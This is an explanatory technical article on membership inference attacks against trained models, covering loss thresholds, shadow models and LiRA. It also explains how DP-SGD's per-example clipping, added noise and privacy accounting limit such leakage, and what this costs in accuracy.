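# How DP-SGD narrows the gap between training and held-out losses, and what a smaller epsilon costs in accuracy

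## Why does a model's loss reveal what it was trained on?

A model's loss can reveal what it was trained on because the loss tends to be lower on training examples than on new ones. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a method for training models on sensitive records such as medical files, reduces this leak by limiting each record's influence on the model and adding random noise. The finished model then reveals little about whether any one person's record was in the training data, but it is usually less accurate.

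### Loss, members and non-members

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each possible label. The loss measures how badly the model did on one example. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

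Training lowers the model's loss on its training examples. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of these examples and computes each one's gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the parameters a short step to lower the batch's average loss. If a model trains on 50,000 records in batches of 500 for 10,000 steps, each record enters about 100 batches, and each time the parameters shift slightly toward fitting it. Part of each shift captures patterns common to many records, which also lowers the loss on new data. The rest fits peculiarities of the record and lowers the loss only on that record.

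An example from the training data is a member, and any other example is a non-member. The loss gap is the mean loss on non-members minus the mean loss on members, and its expected value is called the generalisation error in learning theory. A model with a large gap overfits. The gap can be wide even when accuracy is high. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a public set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Its accuracy was 99.94% on members and 93.63% on test images, but its mean loss was 71 times as high on test images (0.2272) as on members (0.0032).

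Someone who can query the model can exploit that difference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) defines membership inference as deciding, from a record and access to a model, whether the record was in the training data. The harm depends on the data. If a hospital trains a dosage model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues attacked models built from Texas hospital discharge records and guessed membership correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

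In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) question whether such attacks do much damage in practice. They argue that a training set usually covers only part of a population, so other people may match what the attacker knows and the target can plausibly deny being in it. If the set covers everyone, they argue, membership is no secret. This is a good argument when the attacker wants to infer a hidden attribute, but it is weaker for the HIV model, where membership is itself sensitive. They accept that such cases can violate privacy.

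### The gap as an attack

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave an exact formula relating an attacker's success to the loss gap. In their game, a coin toss decides whether the attacker receives an example from the model's training data or one from the general population. The attacker also receives the trained model and has to guess where the example came from. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members correctly called members, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members wrongly called members. The attacker's advantage is the TPR minus the FPR, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect inference.

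Suppose the loss can never exceed some constant B. The attacker looks up the example's loss, guesses "non-member" with probability loss/B, and otherwise guesses "member". Over all members, the chance of a "non-member" guess is then their mean loss divided by B, and the same holds for non-members with their mean loss. Subtracting gives

advantage = (mean loss on non-members − mean loss on members) / B = loss gap / B.

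If the mean training loss is 0.1, the mean test loss is 0.4 and B = 1, the attacker labels 90% of members and 60% of non-members as members. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, 0.3, which equals the gap between the two losses. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attacker is right 65% of the time.

The formula applies to a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, but not directly to cross-entropy, which has no upper limit. With the 0–1 loss, the attack guesses "member" whenever the model predicts the right label. Its advantage is the gap between training and held-out accuracy, which is 6.3 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 network of Jebreel and Sánchez.

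For neural networks, Yeom and colleagues tried a loss threshold, which needs only one query per example. They compared each example's cross-entropy loss with the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 69% of the examples they flagged on CIFAR-10 were members, as were 87% on CIFAR-100, a harder set with 100 classes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the figure was 50.5%, hardly better than chance. The attack caught over 99% of members on all three datasets, but it also flagged many non-members. Jebreel and colleagues calculate a false-positive rate of about 44% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on MNIST.

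A large gap between training and held-out loss is enough to make an attack possible, but a small gap does not rule one out. Yeom and colleagues prove this by constructing a training algorithm that plants responses to secret queries. A colluding attacker who holds the keys can then tell almost perfectly which examples were in the training set, while the loss gap barely changes.

### One model's histogram and one example's spread

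"Member and non-member losses" can refer to either population histograms or per-example distributions. The population histograms show a single trained model's losses on all members and, separately, on all non-members. The per-example distributions show a single example's losses under many models, with one distribution for models trained on data that includes the example and another for models trained on data that omits it.

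The loss-threshold attack is weak because it works on the population histograms. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, ran it on a CIFAR-10 model with 25,000 training images and 92% test accuracy. It was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be surest of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest losses it was right every time, since a very high loss nearly always means that the model did not train on the image. But an easy image has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it, so a single threshold mostly picks out easy images.

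Carlini and colleagues trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each of four images, they plotted the losses from models trained with the image and from models trained without it. Some images had a low loss even when the training data omitted them, while others, the outliers, had a high one. The images also differed, separately, in how easy they were to fit once included. The gap between the two distributions varied considerably from image to image.

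An average loss gap can hide a few examples whose loss depends heavily on whether the model trained on them. Suppose 990 of 1,000 examples have the same loss either way, while the other ten have a loss of 3.0 when left out and 0.1 when included. The mean gap is 0.029, which looks harmless, but an attacker who focuses on those ten can nearly always tell whether the model trained on them.

### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

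To estimate per-example distributions, an attacker needs many models whose training data are known. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models for this purpose. The attacker trains these imitations of the target model on similar data. Carlini and colleagues also used shadow models in their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, which works as follows for a target example x.

1. Draw many random datasets of the same kind as the target model's, put x in half of them, and train a shadow model on each.
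2. Take the probability p that each shadow model gives to x's correct label and convert it to a logit, φ = ln(p/(1 − p)). Unlike raw losses, logits follow a bell curve fairly closely.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the logits from models trained with x and another to the logits from models trained without it.
4. Compute the target model's logit on x and divide its density under the "with" curve by its density under the "without" curve.
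5. Guess "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold, set according to how many false accusations are tolerable.

Suppose the logits for an example x are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 2 for models trained without x and 4 for models trained with it. These averages correspond to losses of 0.127 and 0.018. The target model's logit for x is 5.5, a loss of 0.004. This logit is about 150 times as likely if the model was trained on x as if it wasn't.

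By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test outperforms a threshold on the likelihood ratio at a given false-positive rate. LiRA approaches that ideal only to the extent that its fitted normal distributions are accurate and the logit captures the information the model leaks. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, proves that two newer attacks, RMIA and BASE, are forms of the same likelihood-ratio test with fewer quantities to estimate. RMIA and BASE do better than LiRA with a handful of shadow models, but LiRA generally overtakes them at around 32 to 64. According to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026), LiRA remains the main benchmark for newer attacks.

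Membership inference with shadow models takes a lot of compute. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for most datasets. An "offline" variant reduces the work by training only models without the example being tested, then checking whether the target model's logit on that example is unusually high for a non-member. Jebreel and colleagues cite the compute required as a reason to doubt that real attackers would use the method. But a model's owner who wants to measure leakage can pay for the compute, and most published measurements are of this kind.

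### Scoring an attack

Papers on these attacks commonly report three scores, which can rank the same attacks differently. AUC is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member; random guessing gives 0.5. Advantage is the TPR minus the FPR, and it depends on the attacker's threshold. TPR at a fixed low FPR is the share of members the attacker finds while wrongly flagging a small share of non-members, such as 0.1%. In the example with mean logits of 2 and 4, the AUC is 0.92 and the best possible advantage is 0.68, but the TPR at 0.1% FPR is only 14%.

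Jebreel and Sánchez ran several attacks on their overfitted CIFAR-10 networks, with these results:

| Attack | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| One loss threshold for all examples | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| Offline LiRA | 0.56 | 3.3% |
| Full LiRA | 0.76 | 10.3% |

Offline LiRA has a lower AUC than the plain threshold but finds over thirty times as many members at a low false-positive rate (FPR). Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to explain why the low-FPR figure matters more for privacy. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Only attack A exposes anyone, although both have the same average accuracy.

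Even the low-FPR figure makes an attack look more reliable than it is when members are rare, which is the stronger criticism in the review by Jebreel and colleagues. If one candidate in ten is a member and an attack has a TPR of 10.3% and an FPR of 0.1%, 92% of the candidates it labels as members are members. If one in a hundred is a member, about half of those labels are wrong.

Leakage also varies widely between examples. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) measures the TPR for each CIFAR-10 training image separately, using 20,000 models trained on random halves of those images. At 0.1% FPR, LiRA found 4% of members across the whole dataset, but for the most exposed image the TPR was 99.9%. The worst cases were mislabelled pictures (people labelled "truck") and ambiguous or atypical ones, such as a boat on land. The paper also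 describes a deliberately absurd "defence" that publishes only whether one particular person is in the data. It scores as almost perfectly private when leakage is averaged over a large dataset.

The 99.9% may be somewhat too high. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when all the shadow models draw their data from one fixed pool, their outputs vary less than they would with fresh data, so members and non-members look easier to separate than they are. If each model trains on half the pool, the measured variance can be half the true variance, and a true AUC of 0.92 would be measured as 0.98. The paper also shows that a single threshold on the LiRA score gives different examples different false-positive rates, so a TPR measured at 0.1% FPR across the dataset does not mean that each person has a 0.1% risk of being wrongly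 identified as a member. Both corrections are far too small to explain the gap between 4% and 99.9%.

The average gap still matters. When Jebreel and Sánchez added standard remedies for overfitting, the test loss fell from 71 times the training loss to 1.9 times, and LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, with slightly better test accuracy. The number of passes over the data also matters. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 language models of up to a billion parameters to run LiRA on them. With one pass over the text, the AUC stayed below 0.7. For a 44-million-parameter model, one pass over the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.62, and two passes over half of it gave 0.74.

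But a larger gap between training and held-out accuracy does not always mean that training examples are more exposed. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models had a gap of 10 points, while their ImageNet models, trained on a much larger photo collection, had a gap of 35. Yet the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack at very low false-positive rates.

### Differential privacy

Measurements of this kind cover only the attacks that somebody has tried. Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on the training algorithm that covers every attack and every record. A randomised algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

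Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. For a training algorithm, the outcome is the trained model, and S can be the set of all models that would lead a particular attacker to guess "member". With ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, so if that guess has a 1% chance when the record is absent, it has at most a 2.7% chance, plus δ, when the record is present. With ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000. Yeom and colleagues use the stricter version in which δ is zero, and they replace one record with another instead of removing it.

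The allowance δ has to be very small. An algorithm that picks one of 50,000 records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000, even though it exposes someone every time it runs. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

Differential privacy's condition resembles LiRA's per-example comparison, but LiRA's shadow models vary both the rest of the training data and the randomness of training. Differential privacy holds the rest of the data fixed and considers only the algorithm's randomness. Its inequality must hold for any choice of the other data and for every record, whether it is a boat on land or an ordinary ship. Ordinary SGD offers no useful guarantee of this kind because nothing limits how far one unusual record can move the parameters. DP-SGD limits each record's influence by clipping its gradient,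 then adds noise to mask the influence that remains.

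## What does DP-SGD change in a training step, and where does epsilon come from?

In each training step, DP-SGD clips every example's gradient to a fixed maximum length and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, gives epsilon (ε) using only the amount of noise, the sampling rate, the number of steps and a chosen δ. These inputs don't depend on the training data, so a developer can calculate ε before training starts.

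### One step, in order

Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the algorithm its standard form. For n records, a sampling rate q, a clipping norm C and a noise multiplier σ, it runs as follows:

```
repeat T times:
    batch = each record, independently, with probability q
    total = 0
    for each example x in batch:
        g = gradient of the loss on x
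        total = total + g / max(1, length(g) / C)
    total = total + normal noise in every coordinate
                    (mean 0, standard deviation σ·C)
    parameters = parameters − learning_rate · total / (q·n)
```

In the running example, q is 500/50,000 = 0.01. The batch size averages 500 records and typically varies by about 22 either way.

The second stage takes the most computation. Ordinary training software computes the average gradient of a batch directly, but DP-SGD needs each example's gradient separately because it clips each one before adding them up. Abadi and colleagues wrote a special operator to compute these separate gradients. Many developers already clip the average gradient to keep training stable, but that would not work here, since one record with a very large gradient could still dominate the average.

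The clipping rule leaves a gradient unchanged if its length is at most C and otherwise shrinks it to length C, keeping its direction. The final division uses the planned batch size, 500, because the actual size depends on which examples are in the batch.

Take a model with two parameters, a batch of three examples, C = 1 and σ = 1.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
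| A | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| B | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| C | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, −0.6). If the noise happens to be (1.1, −0.3), the noisy sum is (2.0, −0.9), and dividing by three gives (0.67, −0.30). With a learning rate of 0.1, the first parameter falls by 0.067 and the second rises by 0.030.

Clipping changes the direction of the step here. The average of the three gradients is (1.1, 0.53) before clipping and (0.3, −0.2) after, so the second parameter moves the opposite way. The noise is also larger than the clipped average, but only because the batch has just three examples. With 500 examples, the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of 0.002 per coordinate.

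If example A leaves the batch, the clipped sum becomes (0.3, −1.4). The difference is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and would still have length 1 if A's gradient were a thousand times longer. The privacy proof relies on this cap on what one record can contribute.

The clipping threshold C does not affect the privacy guarantee, because doubling it doubles both the largest possible contribution of one example and the noise. It does affect learning. Papernot, Thakurta and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tempered Sigmoid Activations for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* that a low C distorts the direction of the step and a high C adds more noise than necessary. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients.

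### Why batch normalisation has to go

Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, rescales each example's internal values using their mean and variance across the batch, so one record influences the gradient of every other example. Clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but a single record could change all 500 of them by up to 2C each, and the noise is only large enough to mask a change of C in their sum. The layer also stores running averages of these means and variances in the finished model without any noise.

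Networks for DP-SGD use other layers, such as group normalisation, which rescales an example using only that example's own values.

### One step as a Gaussian mechanism

Suppose first that the batch is fixed except for one record, which is either in it or not. Including the record shifts the sum of clipped gradients by a vector of length at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC in every direction, and only the component of the noisy sum along the shift helps an attacker tell the two cases apart. The shift is at most C/(σC) = 1/σ standard deviations of the noise.

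So the attacker has, at best, one number and must decide whether it came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean 1/σ, both with standard deviation 1. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines privacy in terms of this kind of test. An algorithm is μ-Gaussian differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record, telling which one produced its output is at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ. A step on a fixed batch has μ = 1/σ, which is 1 in the running example.

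Nothing the training program does afterwards with the noisy sum weakens the privacy guarantee, because a calculation on a published number cannot reveal more than the number itself. Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) use this fact in *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* to show that a noisy version of Adam, a popular alternative to SGD, has the same guarantee as noisy SGD.

### Why sampling helps

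A record enters only about one batch in a hundred, and the attacker does not know which batches. Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022) describe the resulting test in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*. If the record is not in the dataset, the attacker's reading z comes from a normal distribution with mean 0. If it is, z comes from that distribution with probability 1 − q and from the shifted one with probability q.

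The evidence in a reading is the ratio of its probability densities under the two cases:

ratio = 1 + q · (e^(z/σ − 1/(2σ²)) − 1).

With σ = 1, a high reading of z = 3 would be 12 times as likely with the record as without it if the record were in every batch. At q = 0.01 it is only 1.11 times as likely, because the record is rarely in the batch and noise alone produces most readings this high.

### Adding up the steps

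The natural logarithm of that ratio is the privacy loss of the step. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) uses the fact that the losses of successive steps add up, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. This accounting assumes the attacker sees every noisy update of the training run, not just the final model.

With 10,000 small random terms, the total is close to a normal distribution. If the record is absent, the loss of one step has a variance of about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which is 0.000172 in the running example. Over T steps the variance is T times as large. When two normal distributions have means μ apart, the privacy loss has variance μ², so matching the variances gives the approximation of Bu and colleagues:

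μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

For the running example, μ is 0.01 × √(10,000 × 1.718) = 1.31. If the attacker knew which 100 or so batches contained the record, μ would be about √100 = 10. Most of the protection in this setting therefore comes from keeping the sampling secret.

A μ-Gaussian guarantee is equivalent to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the curve is

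δ = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Putting in μ = 1.31 and ε = 6 gives Φ(−3.92) − 403 × Φ(−5.23), or 0.000044 − 0.000034 = 0.00001. The running example therefore has an ε of about 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the same formula gives an ε of 6.7 for the same training run, so an ε is hard to interpret without its δ.

The guarantee covers one record and one training run. Papernot and colleagues note that when δ = 0, someone who contributed k records has a guarantee of only kε. Abadi and colleagues note that trying several training settings on the same data also weakens the privacy guarantee.

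### Three kinds of accountant

An accountant is a program that carries out this addition. Early general-purpose rules gave higher values of ε than necessary because they did not use the shape of the noise. For q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, Abadi and colleagues found that the best such rule gave ε = 9.34. Their moments accountant, which tracks the moments of the privacy loss, gave 1.26 for the same run. After 40,000 steps, the two figures were 24.22 and 2.55.

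The moments accountant gives a valid but loose upper bound on ε. Bu and colleagues trained a handwritten-digit classifier with σ = 1.1 for 60 passes over the data. The moments accountant gave ε = 3.01, and the normal approximation gave 2.32. They interpreted the lower value as stronger privacy from a sharper analysis. Part of the difference may be error, because the approximation is exact only in the limit and can underestimate ε. Gopi and colleagues showed that the underestimate can be significant in a case with q = 0.001 and σ = 0.8.

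Their own accountant adds the distributions of the losses numerically and returns nearly equal upper and lower bounds. A developer who publishes an ε should use this kind of method. The normal approximation is better for seeing how the settings interact.

The choice of accounting method moderately affects ε in the running example. The moments accountant gives about 7.5, and the normal approximation gives 6.0. The saddle-point method, a numerical technique that uses the higher moments of the privacy loss as well as its variance, gives 6.2. These figures and all those in the next table are original calculations, not published results, and assume Poisson sampling and δ = 10⁻⁵.

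| Noise multiplier σ | Average batch | Steps T | μ | ε, normal approximation | ε, saddle-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | **500** | **10,000** | **1.31** | **6.0** | **6.2** |
| 2 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.53 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 250 | 10,000 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.62 | 14.0 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 5,000 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 500 | 40,000 | 2.62 | 14.0 | 14.1 |
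| 1 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.85 | 9.1 | 9.4 |

Since μ grows in proportion to q but only with the square root of T, doubling the batch size weakens the privacy guarantee about as much as quadrupling the number of steps. In the last row, doubling the batch size while keeping 100 passes over the data raises ε from 6.2 to 9.4.

Changing the noise multiplier σ affects μ much more when σ is small. Above about 2, e^(1/σ²) − 1 is close to 1/σ², so doubling the noise roughly halves μ. Below 1, the exponential grows rapidly as σ falls, and μ rises much faster. At σ = 0.5, the normal approximation gives μ = 7.3 and an ε of about 57.

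Dataset size affects μ only through q. With ten times as many records and the same batch size and number of steps, μ would fall from 1.31 to 0.13, which is why private training is much easier on large datasets.

### Poisson sampling against shuffling

All of these figures assume that each record enters each batch independently. Much real training software instead shuffles the dataset before each pass and cuts it into batches of equal size. Abadi and colleagues said they built batches this way "for efficiency" and assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis".

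Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, give practical reasons for shuffling instead of Poisson sampling. Picking records at random is slow when the data do not fit in memory, and batches of varying size are awkward for standard software. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) adds that shuffling lets developers use DP-SGD without redesigning their training programs. As a result, developers usually train on shuffled batches but calculate ε as if they had used Poisson sampling.

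The two schemes give different evidence about whether a record was in the training data. In the running example, where one pass is 100 steps, a record has a 37% chance of missing every batch in a pass under Poisson sampling. Finding no sign of the record in a pass is therefore only weak evidence that it was absent from the data. A single step cannot lower the ratio below 0.99, and 100 steps together cannot lower it below about 0.37.

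With shuffling, the record is in exactly one of the 100 batches, so the ratio for the whole pass is the average of 100 terms of the form e^(z/σ − 1/(2σ²)). This average can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the noise is small and all 100 readings are low, the attacker can be nearly sure that the record was not in the dataset.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, showed that the gap between the guarantees for shuffled and Poisson-sampled batches can be substantial over a single pass, and advised caution in reporting privacy parameters. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, extended the analysis to many passes and again found large gaps. Both papers establish lower bounds on the privacy loss, so better accounting could not justify the Poisson figure for shuffled training in those settings. If the running example used shuffled batches,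 its ε of 6 would be unproven, and the true ε could be higher. Ertan and van Dijk derive the minimum noise that shuffled training needs, which affects the accuracy it can reach.

A third scheme draws a fresh random batch of exactly 500 records at every step. Its privacy guarantee can be much weaker than that of Poisson sampling, even though the two schemes are almost the same. In *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) give realistic DP-SGD settings where ε is about 1 with Poisson sampling and above 10 with fixed-size batches.

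Analyses of fixed-size batches also often use the stricter definition of neighbouring datasets, in which one record replaces another. The sum can then change by up to 2C, because the replacement removes one clipped gradient and may add another pointing in the opposite direction.

Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, tabulates ε for this combination. With q and σ from the running example and δ = 10⁻⁶, the standard numerical method gives an ε of 17 after 1,000 steps and more than 20 by 2,000 steps. Poisson sampling, with records added or removed, gives about 7 after 10,000 steps. Much of the difference comes from what each guarantee is defined to hide, and the training programs could be nearly identical. Two published values of ε are therefore comparable only if they use the same δ, sampling scheme and definition of neighbours.

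Bok also found that numerical accountants, long thought to give the tightest bounds, don't always do so for fixed-size batches. With σ = 2 and 16,000 steps, they give ε = 11.8, while an improved method related to the moments accountant gives ε = 10.5. Both are valid upper bounds, so the smaller one is the better guarantee.

A developer can fix a mismatch between sampling and accounting by changing either one. One option is to use the Poisson sampling that the accounting assumes. Chua and colleagues showed how to do this at scale with massively parallel computation, and *DP-λCGD* (2026) describes Poisson sampling as having the strongest known guarantees among sampling schemes.

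The other way is to use a sampler that is nearly as convenient as shuffling and has its own privacy analysis. In random allocation, as *Counting on Dummies* (2026) defines it, each record goes into a fixed number of steps chosen at random, independently of the other records. When each record goes into one step per pass, this is also called balls-and-bins sampling. Ertan and van Dijk describe these schemes as keeping the practicality of shuffling, with privacy accounting close to that of Poisson sampling. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) extends the accounting to training methods that correlate the noise between steps.

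## How do clipping and noise bring the two loss distributions together?

Clipping limits how much training on a record can lower that record's loss, and the noise randomly shifts the loss by a similar amount. The record's loss distribution over models trained with it therefore overlaps the distribution over models trained without it. DP-SGD also fits the training set as a whole less closely than ordinary SGD does, so training losses rise towards held-out losses.

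### One record in one step

Let g be the gradient of the loss on record x at the current parameters, and |g| its length. If the parameters move by a small vector Δ, the loss on x changes by about g · Δ, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. In DP-SGD, Δ is −η/B times the noisy sum of clipped gradients, where η is the learning rate and B the planned batch size. Three things in that sum affect the loss on x:

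- The other records in the batch change it by the same amount whether or not x is a member.
- If x is in the batch, its own clipped gradient points the same way as g and has length min(|g|, C). It lowers the loss on x by (η/B) · |g| · min(|g|, C).
- The noise has a standard deviation of σC along any direction, including g. It changes the loss on x by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation (η/B) · σC · |g|.

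The size of x's own effect relative to the noise is therefore

shift / spread = min(|g|, C) / (σC) ≤ 1/σ.

The learning rate and the batch size cancel, leaving the same limit of 1/σ that the privacy accounting gives for one step on a fixed batch.

### Over the whole run

Now suppose that g stays the same throughout training. Over T steps, x enters about qT batches, and the reductions in its loss add up to qT times the one-step amount. The noise draws are independent and partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows only with √T. The ratio becomes

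shift / spread = q√T · min(|g|, C) / (σC) ≤ q√T/σ.

In the running example, the limit is 0.01 × 100 / 1 = 1, or 0.5 with σ = 2. The number of batches that contain x also varies, by about 10 above or below 100, but this adds only half a percent to the spread.

The next table applies the formulas to three records in the running example, with C = 1, σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.05.

| Gradient length | Fall in own loss, no clipping | Fall in own loss, clipping | Spread from noise | Ratio, no clipping | Ratio, clipping |
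|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

Without clipping, the ratio grows in proportion to the gradient's length and has no upper limit. Mislabelled and atypical records tend to have long gradients, so noise that hides an ordinary record would not hide them. At a ratio of 10, the losses with and without the record would hardly ever overlap.

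Without noise, clipping still limits the shift to 0.1 for the longest gradient, but only the ordinary randomness of training hides that shift. How well it does so depends on the other records. If their clipped gradients each have a component of 0.1C along g, chance variation in which records join the batch moves the sum along g by about √500 × 0.1C = 2.2C per step, more than the DP noise does at σ = 1. If no other record's gradient has a component along g, random batches add no variation in that direction, and even a small shift is easy to detect. DP noise has the same size in every direction, so it also hides the shift caused by a record that resembles no others.

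*Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings* (2026) models DP-SGD as a continuous random process. In this model, clipping changes the average direction of travel, DP noise adds a variance of C²σ²/B² to every coordinate of the step, and random batches add v/B, where v is the variance of a single record's gradient in that coordinate. If gradients of length C varied equally across a million parameters, v would be C²/1,000,000, and at σ = 1 and B = 500 the DP noise would add 2,000 times as much variance as the random batches. Real gradients vary far more in some directions than in others, so the ratio differs widely between directions.

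### Why the model can still learn

The noise that hides one record has much less effect on patterns that many records share. Suppose each of the 500 records in a batch has a component of only 0.1C along some common direction. Together they contribute 50C per step, or 500,000C over 10,000 steps if the gradients keep pointing the same way. The noise along that direction adds up to about 100C, so the shared signal is about 5,000 times as large. A single record contributes at most 100C over the run, about the same as the noise.

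*Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective* (Ding, Lei et al., 2025) describes the same division with pictures of cars. The wheels appear in many pictures and help to predict the label, while the background varies and doesn't help. A model can lower its training loss by learning either, but only the wheels help on new pictures. Fitting the background lowers the loss only on members, and DP noise hides this part of learning best. If ten records share a rare pattern, their joint ratio can reach 10 in the running example, so the model can learn the pattern, but much less reliably than a common one.

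### From the ratio to attack success

If a record's losses with and without training on it follow two normal distributions with the same spread, the ratio determines how well an attacker can tell them apart. The AUC is Φ(ratio/√2), and the TPR at a 1% FPR is Φ(ratio − 2.33). These figures are for a record at the clipping limit in the running example:

| σ | Ratio q√T/σ | μ from the accounting | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
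|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 3% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 2% |

The attacker behind these figures knows both distributions exactly. A real one has to estimate them from shadow models and would do worse.

The ratio is the large-σ limit of the μ formula from the accounting, μ ≈ q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). The two agree to within 2% at σ = 4, but μ is 31% larger at σ = 1. μ is larger because an attacker who sees every update can pick out the most revealing steps, whereas the final loss in the linear model depends only on the sum of the updates.

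Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, reach a similar formula for an attacker who sees every step. At each step the record is either in the batch or not, and they approximate these two cases with a single normal distribution whose mean shifts by q times the clipped gradient. In their game one record replaces another, which doubles the shift. The attacker's best advantage in the running example is about 0.68, compared with 0.38 when the record is only added or removed. They checked the approximation against a numerical accountant at q = 0.001. For σ of at least 1, the error was at most 0.01 over 50 passes through the data and about 0.02 over 100. Below σ = 1 the error was large, for the same reason that q√T/σ and μ differ there.

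### How well the linear picture predicts real leakage

*The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attacker who sees only the final model, assuming that every loss is linear. The problem then reduces to one number, the sum of T noise draws, which has a standard deviation of σ√T. If the record is present, the number also includes the count of batches that contained it, which averages qT. These are the spread and shift derived above, and they give the running example an ε of about 4.5 at δ = 10⁻⁵, compared with 6.2 when the attacker sees every step.

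To test the estimate, they planted a canary, an unusual record meant to be easy to detect, in half of 1,024 CIFAR-10 models and tried to tell the two halves apart. They also varied the batch size while keeping accuracy at about 78% to 80%:

| Average batch | ε, standard accounting | ε, linear estimate | ε that the attacks demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
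| 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |

In an experiment that fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 on chat data, reducing the batch size from 2,048 to 512 raised the standard ε from 8 to 26, but the linear estimate stayed at about 6 and the measured value at about 2. Smaller batches with less noise can leave q√T/σ almost unchanged while μ rises sharply.

The attacks fell well short of the linear estimate on real data. They came close to it when Steinke and colleagues gave the canary a constant gradient at the clipping limit and every other record a gradient of zero, which made the assumption true. The formula is therefore accurate for a record whose gradient points in the same direction throughout training. In a real network, a record's gradient changes and other records interfere with it.

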